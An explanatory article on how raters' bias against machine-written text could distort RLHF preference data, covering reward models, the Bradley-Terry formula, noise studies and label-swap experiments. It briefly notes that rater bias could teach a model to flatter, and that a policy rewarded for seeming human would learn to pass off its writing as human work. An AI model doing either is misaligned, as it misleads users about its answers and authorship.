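# Rater bias against machine-written text in human preference data for training language models

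## How human ratings train a language model

Rater bias against machine-written text is the tendency to judge writing as worse because one believes a machine produced it. It matters for AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgments of which response is better. Developers pay or recruit raters to make these judgments, usually through outside firms. A rater typically reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then use these choices to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

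### One prompt through the pipeline

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model will ramble on from a question as readily as answer it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of legislation and calendar trivia. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds in the right format, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

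A developer might give the model the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" and sample two responses. Response A explains that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. Response B is longer and more fluent, but wrongly says that cold makes things lighter. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

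Both responses normally come from the model under training or a close relative of it. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that this is because models differ in their writing habits, and ratings are most useful when they cover the kind of text that the next round of training will change. The rater may have a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. The choice is only relative. If both explanations of floating ice had been wrong, the rater could still have picked the less wrong one, and the dataset would have listed it as the winner.

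Next, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, on many thousands of such pairs. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that this number is higher for the responses that raters chose. Once trained, it can score responses that no rater has read.

The last step uses those scores. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy, generates responses to a fresh batch of prompts. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the developer does this without restraint it goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what raters like, and enough optimization against an approximation produces text that scores well and reads badly. So developers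 subtract a penalty for straying. In symbols, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The KL term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving.

By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. In that final stage, the reward model takes the raters' place, so whatever it learned from their earlier choices, sound or unsound, shapes the policy. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method known as direct preference optimization, but this still relies on the raters' choices.

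As of 2026, developers use human ratings alongside model judges (language models that do the rater's job) and automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its training material. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more and that of a model judge's at under a cent, yet finds that model judges have clearly not replaced human raters. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while the output of model judges is the reverse. A widespread prejudice among raters against machine-written text would be an exception to that rule, and it would be a concern because it is a bias rather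 than noise.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To train a reward model, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the correct explanation of floating ice a score of 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the correct response 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95.

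The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount does not change the prediction. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5, for example, would give the same 73 percent.

For each pair of responses, training minimizes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so less expected choices produce larger losses. If the model gives the correct response a probability of 0.73, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, when the rater picks that response. When the rater picks the wrong one, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other harder than a correct choice would have pushed them apart. Over many judgments of similar pairs, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted probability of choosing a response equals the share of raters who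 chose it. If 73 percent choose one response, its score settles 1 above the other's.

The fitted scores reproduce how often raters choose one response over another, whatever their reasons. A response can win because it is correct, because it is long, or because a tired rater clicked on the left option, and the training data records each of these wins in the same way.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

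Raters make plenty of mistakes, and RLHF works anyway. The explanation is that mistakes with no pattern mostly cancel.

In the ice example, raters would pick the correct response 73 percent of the time. If one choice in five is reversed at random, the correct response wins 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 of the comparisons, or about 64 percent. The reward model's gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but the correct response still scores higher, as it would at any rate of random reversal below one half. Sampling error remains, but it shrinks with more data. With 100 judgments, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Developers rarely buy 100 judgments of the same pair, and often buy only one, so the averaging happens across pairs. A single set of parameters has to fit thousands of comparisons between sound and unsound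 explanations, so one careless choice on the ice question has little effect.

Now suppose that all the raters prefer longer responses, and that the wrong explanation of floating ice is longer, which adds 1.5 points to its score with every rater. The gap becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the correct response wins only 38 percent of the time. Collecting ten thousand judgments would only make that estimate more precise, to within about half a percentage point, and the reward model would confidently rank the wrong answer first. The reward model can also detect length from the text, so the preference would carry over to prompts unrelated to ice.

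Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the general version of this argument about a different cause, the stress that raters may be under as they work. If the effects on individual raters are independent and centered on the true preference, they act like extra noise and average out as the dataset grows. If the effects persistently push ratings in one direction, they remain after the ratings are combined. This can happen even when raters don't influence one another, as long as each of them leans the same way. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but has no measurements yet. This part of its reasoning is arithmetic, though, and does not depend on stress being the cause.

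Experiments support fairly well the view that random labeling errors do limited harm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of preference pairs after swapping the winner and loser in a random portion of them. With 10 percent of the pairs swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting which response had won fell by 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent until 30 percent of the labels were wrong, and fell to chance only at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a similar test in which noise had changed about a third of 300,000 labels. The trend seen with clean labels persisted but was slightly less regular, which the paper attributes to the noise needing more comparisons to average out. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance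 of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that training the final language model remained worthwhile even with 45 percent of the preferences wrong.

Random errors leave the ranking unchanged, but they do weaken the signal, as the shrinking gap in the ice example suggests. Wu measured this too. The average gap between winning and losing scores had halved by the time 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger. Accuracy, the figure developers usually watch, barely changed. The scores also depended more on response length as the labels got worse, so even random errors can leave a reward model relying on a superficial feature.

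The evidence on patterned errors is thinner and less consistent. The 2024 noise study found that three kinds of noise did about the same harm at the same rate, which would suggest that only the number of mistakes matters. Later results suggest otherwise. When Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, all among the pairs with the smallest gap in score, the signal nearly vanished. The same number of swaps among the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu's test varied where the errors fell, which is not quite the same as making them lean in one direction. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) comes closer to testing errors of that kind. It tested small models that combine the scores of several model judges to predict human preference. These models handled random variation in the human ratings but performed poorly when the distortion was systematic.

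Raters make both independent and shared mistakes, and a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind allows a rough estimate of the mixture. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people recruited online check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence, from 5.5 ratings on average, was right 80.6 percent of the time. Five raters who were each right 75 percent of the time and erred independently would reach about 90 percent by majority vote. Most of that expected gain did not appear, probably because raters tended to go wrong on the same sentences. Some of those sentences were presumably just hard to check, but shared difficulty has the same effect on a majority vote as shared prejudice, and hiring more raters of the same kind removes neither.

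### The suspected problem

Machine-written text may lead many raters to make the same mistake. Suppose raters apply an AI penalty, meaning that they score the same text lower when they believe a machine wrote it. They would then mark some correct responses wrong or rank them below worse ones (false rejections). The reward model would learn to score similar responses too low, and training would steer the policy away from them.

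Developers of language models already know that raters have biases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI, includes human bias among the difficulties of learning from rater feedback. Its main example is that reward models are known to favor longer responses, perhaps because informative answers tend to be long or because raters simply like length. Raters who are tired or cannot follow the content may also fall back on assuming that longer is better. The paper then lists biases from the psychological literature that could affect ratings. Egocentric bias might lead raters to endorse whatever matches their own beliefs and so teach a model to flatter. Others include a tendency to agree, an aversion to risk, and giving too much weight to whatever comes first or last. Distrust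 of machine-written text is not on the list, but the omission proves little, since Shah and colleagues call the list incomplete and expect new biases to become relevant as the rating task gets harder. They suggest either avoiding situations in which a bias is extreme or modeling the bias explicitly and correcting for it.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found that raters favored text labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was false. They suggest in their closing discussion that this bias could affect models trained with RLHF if raters reward text they perceive as human. They did not test this, and they trained no reward model or policy on the raters' choices.

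## When a lower score for machine-written text is an error

Suppose a rater scores an explanation 7 out of 10 believing that a person wrote it, and would have scored the same words 6 believing that a language model did. The one-point difference is the AI penalty:

AI penalty = score if the rater believes a person wrote the text − score if the rater believes a machine wrote it

A rater's bias against machine-written text is the score they give a text when they believe a person wrote it, minus the score they give the same text when they believe a machine wrote it, whether or not the belief is true. The text doesn't change, so its real faults don't affect the difference. A negative value means the rater favors text they believe a machine wrote. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) points out that much of the evidence for an AI penalty comes from comparing different texts by people and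 machines, which leaves open whether readers reacted to the author or to the writing. It is cleaner to show several groups the same text and change only the stated author.

The size of the penalty does not settle whether it is a mistake. That depends on what the developer asked the rater to judge.

### Four cases

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a rater would accept a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes from a mathematician but rejects it from a chatbot, the rejection is an error. Accepting an invalid proof because it came from a chatbot would be just as wrong. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a 1998 experiment on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. People who judge correctness may also show no leaning. In *Understanding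 the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judged whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct. Some believed that human economists had written the answers and others that AI chatbots had, and participants did not systematically favor the economists.

Judging a news summary is less clear-cut than judging a proof, but the rater can still compare the summary with the article. Zhu and colleagues gave raters an article with two summaries, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which presented "the most relevant information in a clear manner". Without authorship labels, 45.0 percent chose the person's summary. With correct labels the share rose to 60.8 percent, and with the labels swapped it fell to 23.5 percent. The labels did not change the summaries' relevance or clarity, so the 37-point difference between correct and swapped labels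 is error by the standard of the question.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two labeled results correspond to score differences of about 0.44 and −1.18. The labels helped the person's summary in one condition and hurt it in the other, so the advantage of a human label over a machine label is half the distance between those numbers, or about 0.8. In the example of floating ice, the gap between the correct and the incorrect explanation was 1. Comparing the two labels with each other can't show how much of the 0.8 is a penalty for the machine label and how much is a bonus for the human one.

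A reader may reasonably care who wrote a poem. Someone who reads a poem about a parent's death as a record of grief loses something on learning that nobody grieved. Authorship can therefore be part of an honest answer about which poem the reader values more, but it is irrelevant to how well a passage matches a given style. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 percent of the time with true labels and 61.5 percent with swapped ones. Judging style is subjective, but changing the label doesn't change how well a passage matches the style.

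The case for caring who wrote a text is strongest for something like a condolence letter, because part of its message is that somebody took the time to write it. Two experiments on similar messages support this. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 participants in Japan read texts and rate the supposed author, then rate the author again after being told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text. (GPT-4o had written all of the texts.) Ratings fell further as the stated percentage rose. Trust and likability fell more for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in the hospital, than for descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry. In a study described in The Conversation, Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed more than 1,300 Americans messages such as an emailed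 apology. Participants who knew that AI had written a message called the sender "lazy" and "insincere", while those who believed a person had written the same words chose "genuine" and "thoughtful". Both experiments asked about the sender, and it is arguably fair to rate a friend lower for having AI write an apology.

A rater in preference work, by contrast, might compare two drafts of a condolence letter that a user asked the model to write. The rater has to judge which draft would serve the user better, and the belief that a machine wrote one of them is as irrelevant to that judgment as it was for the news summary.

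Even a legitimate objection to machine authorship makes a poor training signal, because training can change a policy's words but not the fact that a machine produced them. If the policy earns more reward whenever raters think a human wrote its poems, it will learn to write poems that pass for human work, which is not what the objecting reader wanted. A developer who took the objection seriously might instead train the model to respond differently when a user requests a letter about someone who has died. The model could ask for the user's own memories of the person, or suggest that the user write the letter.

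Raters often get a vaguer question than the one about summaries, such as which response is more helpful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The paper treats stable answers, over time and across different wordings, as a sign that a preference is genuine, but warns that consistency checks alone cannot catch a difference in interpretation. A rater who takes "better" to include "written by a person" could pass every such check while judging something the developer did not ask about.

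### Judgments that resemble the penalty

Many people dislike habits common in model output, such as stock phrases and needless bullet points. A rater who dislikes them in human writing too will give the same score under either label, so this dislike adds nothing to the AI penalty. Raters' explanations are a poor guide to whether they are reacting to the style or the label. In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, participants complained in 132 of 929 comments that the writing was mechanical or unnatural. They were explaining why their ratings had changed, yet they had already read and rated the same words before hearing about AI. Haverals and Martin likewise report that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the label.

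A belief that machines are unreliable is harder to separate, because it does move the score when the label changes. Antoniou offers a model that helps. The rater starts with a belief about the average quality of answers from a source, μ, and then reads the answer and forms an impression of its quality, s. The model implies that the rater's estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimated quality = w · μ + (1 − w) · s

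The weight w is larger when the answer is hard to judge. The rater may also simply dislike answers from a source, which takes a further amount c off their value. Writing H for human and A for algorithm, the AI penalty comes to

w · (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Suppose a rater believes that people's answers average 7 out of 10 and machines' answers average 5. If the rater can judge a machine's answer only roughly and gives this belief a weight w of 0.5, the belief lowers the score by 1 point. If the rater can check the answer well and w is 0.1, the belief lowers the score by only 0.2 points. A dislike of machine-written text that lowers the score by 1 point does so however easily the rater can check the answer. Researchers can't distinguish belief from dislike by varying only the label, but they could by also varying how easily raters can check the answer.

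Someone who cannot check an answer but must decide whether to act on it can sensibly rely on an accurate belief about its source. A rater who does the same gives the developer little new information, because the developer already knows the model's average error rate and is paying to learn about the particular response. The two responses in a preference pair also usually come from the same model, so its average error rate gives no reason to prefer either one.

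Some raters might also score machine-written text low on purpose, perhaps because they object to the technology or to training their own replacement. In the data, their scores look the same as sincere low scores. But these raters know that the answer is good, so clearer instructions would not help, though paying them for accuracy might.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied distrust of machines well before chatbots, mostly for forecasts and advice. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Across five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (their own or, in one study, someone else's). In four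 of the studies, some participants had first seen the model's forecasts and the true results, while others had watched a human forecast, both or neither.

The model was more accurate every time. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, including many who had just seen it beat the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

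Logg and colleagues note that participants in this work who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The aversion came from watching the model err, though people often cite the work as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. This is a concern for preference data because raters read a model's mistakes every working day. However, raters can inspect the finished answer, whereas these participants were betting on forecasts they had not yet seen.

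How much people prefer a human to an algorithm also depends on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, they ran online advertisements for advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of viewers clicked on the human version and 0.5 percent on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. In another experiment, participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. They relied on the algorithm about half as much when told that feelings drive stock prices as when told that numbers do. That difference nearly disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

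Logg and colleagues found the opposite of aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and then guessed again. The estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses, but some were told it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. On average, people moved 45 percent of the way toward the estimate when they thought it was an algorithm's and 30 percent when they thought it was other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 if told it came from an algorithm and 149 if told it came from people. The pattern held for predicting the chart positions of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. The 119 researchers in the field who tried to predict the attraction result expected aversion on average. Appreciation weakened when participants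 had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Two meta-analyses partly reconcile these findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the domain and the name given to the AI. The other meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan summarizes, covered more than 160 studies and found that people appreciated AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need personalization.

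On that account, raters should be least biased against machine-written text when checking a proof and most biased when reading a condolence letter. The news summary results don't fit this well. Choosing the clearer summary is a fairly objective task that needs no personalization, yet raters still strongly preferred summaries labeled as human-written. Perhaps people think humans write better, whatever the subject. If so, findings about forecasts and advice will apply only loosely to preference work.

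### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that people value a text more when they think it took longer to write. Todasco and Cesare had 254 Americans read one of two very short stories written by the language model Claude. The story carried a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. Readers who saw the human name estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write, while those who saw Claude's name estimated 6 minutes. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, but this is only a correlation, and people who liked a story may have assumed that it took longer.

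Despite the difference in perceived effort, the label had no reliable effect on ratings. Stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's. That gap could be chance, or it could be a real penalty that the study was too small to detect. Stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain by an AI penalty alone.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports a much larger project, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants. Learning that AI was involved lowered evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The gap of 0.2 points that Todasco and Cesare could not distinguish from zero is about 4 percent, so the two results may not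 conflict. In the larger project, participants who believed that AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and this accounted statistically for at least part of the lower evaluations. Describing the AI in more human terms, or as a collaborator, did not reliably shrink the penalty.

Readers may also expect machine-written text to contain mistakes. In the comments that Nakano and colleagues collected, the most common complaint was doubt about the author's credibility or expertise, which appeared in 144 participants' responses. Of these, 76 concerned descriptive or analytical texts and only 7 concerned personal messages. Complaints about lost warmth and sincerity were more common for personal messages (22) than for descriptive texts (7). Expecting mistakes is therefore the most likely reason that readers give factual answers lower scores. That expectation can be wrong, however. Zhu and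 colleagues checked a sample of the model-written texts in their experiments and noticed no invented facts.

They suspect "human ego", a reluctance to concede creative and intellectual superiority to machines, but did not test this. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants bet on the model more readily when the alternative was another person's forecast than when it was their own, which hints that ego plays a part, though this compares separate studies. However, pride in one's own forecast is not quite the same as pride in being human, and a rater comparing two responses has usually written neither of them.

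If raters mark machine-written answers down because they expect errors, the penalty should shrink as the answers become easier to check. If the penalty comes from concern about effort or authenticity, or from pride, a rater could verify every line of a proof and still like it less because a machine wrote it.

### The worry in five premises

Even if raters penalize machine-written text, a reward model learns the bias only if premises 1 to 4 below all hold. Premise 5 concerns how far the bias then distorts the policy.

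1. **Raters penalize text that they believe a machine wrote.** But Antoniou found no such penalty when people judged whether answers were correct, which is the kind of judgment where it would do most harm.
2. **In preference work, that belief differs between the two responses.** Raters generally know that a model wrote both, so they may mark both down equally.
3. **The recorded choices therefore shift.** When one response is clearly better, a small penalty lowers its score in the rater's mind without changing which response the rater picks.
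4. **The reward model learns the shift.** A reward model receives the text and not the rater's beliefs, so it can learn the penalty only if raters' suspicions follow features of the text.
5. **Training the policy amplifies it.** The KL term holds the policy back, and automatic checks reward a correct answer however mechanical it sounds.

Premise 2 matters most for the arithmetic. Suppose the 0.8-point penalty from the news-summary experiment applies to the floating-ice example. If raters think both explanations are machine-written, both lose 0.8 points, and the correct one keeps its 1-point lead and still wins 73 percent of the time. If they suspect only the correct one, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points and it wins 55 percent of the time. The 0.8-point figure comes from raters who read explicit labels, and raters who only suspect a machine may react less strongly.

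## Experiments that change only the stated author

Researchers have tested the first of these premises, that raters penalize text they believe a machine wrote, far more than the other four. Most tests change only the text's stated author, and their results vary widely. Swapping the authorship labels shifted about a third of raters' choices in one set of experiments, but the labels had no measurable effect in an experiment with 1,601 participants.

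### Blind, correct and swapped labels

The fullest version of the design splits raters into three groups. All raters compare the same pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and pick the better text in each pair. The blind group sees no author labels, the correct-label group sees who wrote each text, and the swapped-label group sees the two labels reversed. Each rater stays in one group, since anyone who saw the same pair twice under different labels would soon guess the purpose of the experiment.

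Correct labels alone can't show whether raters are responding to the label or the writing. In the news-summary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, raters usually chose the person's summary when the labels were correct. They may have done so because it was better written or because they liked the label. Swapping the labels helps distinguish these explanations, since raters responding to the writing would still choose the person's summary, while those responding to the label would switch to the machine's.

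The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into simple arithmetic. Let q be how much higher raters score the human-written text on its merits, and let a be the advantage of a human label over a machine label. The score difference between the human-written text and the machine-written one is then

correct labels: q + a

swapped labels: q − a

Half the difference between these two results is a, and half their sum is q. For the news summaries, a is the 0.8 points calculated earlier and q is about −0.4. Raters slightly preferred the machine's summaries on merit, but the correct labels hid this preference. The blind raters also leaned toward the machine's summaries.

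This arithmetic assumes that a label has the same effect whichever text it is attached to. That would not be true in some cases, such as if raters recognized false labels as false. If the assumption holds, the blind result should fall near the midpoint of the two labeled results. In the two studies described next, it falls within 3 percentage points of the midpoint on every task.

### Rephrasing, summarizing and persuading

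Zhu and colleagues ran all three conditions on three tasks. For each task, they drew 200 human-written texts at random from a public dataset and had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B) each write a counterpart of similar length, making 600 pairs. In the rephrasing task, raters compared the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article with a model's rewrite and chose the more readable one. The summarization task is described above. In the persuasion task, raters read two short arguments on a topic such as whether social media companies should verify users' identities, and chose the one that supported the argument more.

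Three raters judged each pair in each condition, for a total of 600 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 16,200 judgments. There were fewer raters than judgments because one rater could judge up to three pairs in a condition. No rater could work in more than one condition of the same task.

In the rephrasing task, blind raters chose the original Wikipedia paragraph 48.8 percent of the time. Correct labels raised this to 64.8 percent, and swapped labels lowered it to 31.6 percent. The persuasion results were nearly identical, at 48.9, 63.7 and 31.6 percent. Which of the three models had written the competing text hardly mattered. With swapped labels, the original paragraph won 31.2 to 32.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

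The paper's abstract says that raters favored human-labeled text "by a preference score of over 30%", which is easy to misread. The figure appears to be the relative rise from the blind condition to the correct-label condition. Going from 48.8 to 64.8 percent is an increase of about a third, but only 16 percentage points. (For persuasion, the paper's text gives a relative rise of 26.1 percent, although its own table implies about 30.)

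The blind condition was also flawed because raters had to guess which text a person had written before choosing the one they preferred. They did little better than chance, with 49.9 percent guessing wrong for rephrasing, 43.1 percent for summaries and 50.1 percent for persuasion. But the question made them think about authorship, and some may then have favored the text they had just called human. The blind shares are therefore an imperfect measure of the texts' quality. Comparing correct with swapped labels avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the blind raters.

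### Literary style

Haverals and Martin did not mention AI in their blind condition. They took thirty passages from the English translation of Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 then rewrote the plainest version of the story in each of the thirty styles, following a one-line instruction, and the researchers used its output without selecting or editing. Each participant compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that fit the style better, which gave 2,780 choices in all.

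Readers shown no author labels chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time, about midway between the rates with correct labels (47.8 percent) and swapped labels (61.5 percent). The gap between correct and swapped labels is unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95 percent confidence intervals (44.6 to 51.0 and 58.4 to 64.6) are well apart.

Both studies fit on one scale, the share of choices that went to the human-written text:

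| Task | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gap between correct and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summarization (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |

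In Bradley-Terry terms, a human label was worth between 0.67 and 0.81 points in the first three tasks and 0.28 in the last.

### Why the two studies differ

The labels can't easily explain why the effect was so much smaller for literary style. Haverals and Martin labeled one passage "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", while Zhu and colleagues wrote only "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". A famous author's name should have widened the gap, although 69 percent of Haverals and Martin's participants were unfamiliar with the book. Yet the effect Zhu and colleagues found was more than twice as large. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis of data from a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, points out that the human label in that experiment also always came with the name of a known poet.

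A likelier explanation is that some pairs of texts differed more in quality than others. Suppose a human label adds 0.8 points to a text's score. If raters find two texts equally good, they choose the one with the human label 69 percent of the time and the same text with the machine label 31 percent of the time, a gap of 38 percentage points. If they find one text 2 points better than the other, they choose it 94 percent of the time with the human label and 77 percent with the machine label, a gap of 17 percentage points. The label adds the same amount in both cases, but it changes fewer choices when one text is much better.

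The two texts in each of Zhu and colleagues' pairs were similar. A model's rewrite of a Wikipedia paragraph says much the same thing as the original, at about the same length. Queneau and GPT-4 often handled the same instruction quite differently. For the style called "Feminine", Queneau wrote a 432-word stream of consciousness and GPT-4 wrote 135 restrained words. Raters can have strong preferences within individual pairs even when the overall blind result is near 50 percent, if about as many pairs favor the person as the machine.

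The raters differed too. Zhu and colleagues hired theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for small payments, and accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80 percent. At the median speed, the pay comes to between $8 and $9 an hour. The researchers checked the work by hand and replaced any answer that took under 20 seconds, a lenient cutoff for reading a news article and two summaries. Haverals and Martin recruited through Prolific, a similar site aimed at researchers, paid about $16 an hour and removed 22 people who failed attention checks. Nearly all their participants had degrees, and 59 percent read every day.

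Careless raters could either shrink or enlarge the effect. Raters who click at random ignore the label, which shrinks the effect, but raters in a hurry might rely on the label instead of reading. Haverals and Martin's timings suggest that even careful readers do this a little, since participants took about 116 seconds per comparison without labels and about 90 with them.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed can only be guessed. For preference data, how similar the texts are probably matters more, because two responses from the same model tend to be alike, and a small bias can decide many choices between them.

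### One text at a time

Most experiments on the AI penalty show each participant a single text and ask for a score. With this design, researchers can add a group that scores the same text with no label, to test whether people are punishing the machine label or rewarding the human one. But such experiments usually take all their texts from one kind of source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that they can then measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source.

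The label may also have less effect when raters judge a single text. The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and machine profiles, as raters do when they see a pair with one label of each kind.

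Todasco and Cesare's short-story experiment changed only the stated author and found no reliable penalty. The human byline read "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and the other credited "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". The researchers recruited 300 people, then excluded 43 who could not afterwards identify the author they had seen and a few who had not followed the story. That left three groups of about 85, large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not the 0.2-point gap between the two bylines.

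The small average may also hide a split among readers. People who disliked AI preferred the human byline, while people who liked it showed little or no preference. Participants who felt more positive about AI were more willing to recommend the stories under either byline, but the increase per standard deviation of positive feeling was 1.17 points under Claude's byline and 0.39 under the human one.

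*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found clearer evidence against the penalty in relationship advice. The researchers showed participants advice written by people and by AI, each with a human label, an AI label or neither. Participants rated the AI's advice higher on overall quality whichever label it carried. The researchers had predicted that an AI label would lower the scores. However, 31 percent of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task, and the researchers concede that the labels may have made too little impression.

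### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

The evidence for a penalty on single texts comes mainly from the 16 experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. An earlier preprint from the same project, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that the AI label had no meaningful effect on evaluations of short stories and found a penalty only for first-person poems. They withdrew it in June 2024, saying that it no longer accurately reflected what their newer data suggested.

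The later experiments typically had between 900 and 3,500 participants. Each person read one poem or story, usually by ChatGPT, and was told that it came from an AI or from a human writer, most often "a participant in a prior study". They then rated its quality, creativity and enjoyability, or its general appeal. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, as mentioned earlier, but not on every measure in every experiment. In one experiment with 2,755 readers, the label reduced enjoyment but had no significant effect on rated quality or creativity.

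The researchers spent much of the project trying to eliminate the penalty. They changed the narrator from first to third person, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens or robots. Some participants first read an article about how capable AI had become. Occasionally a change seemed to work, but that result did not recur in the next experiment. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, quotes Raj as saying they had tried to "break" the effect and could not.

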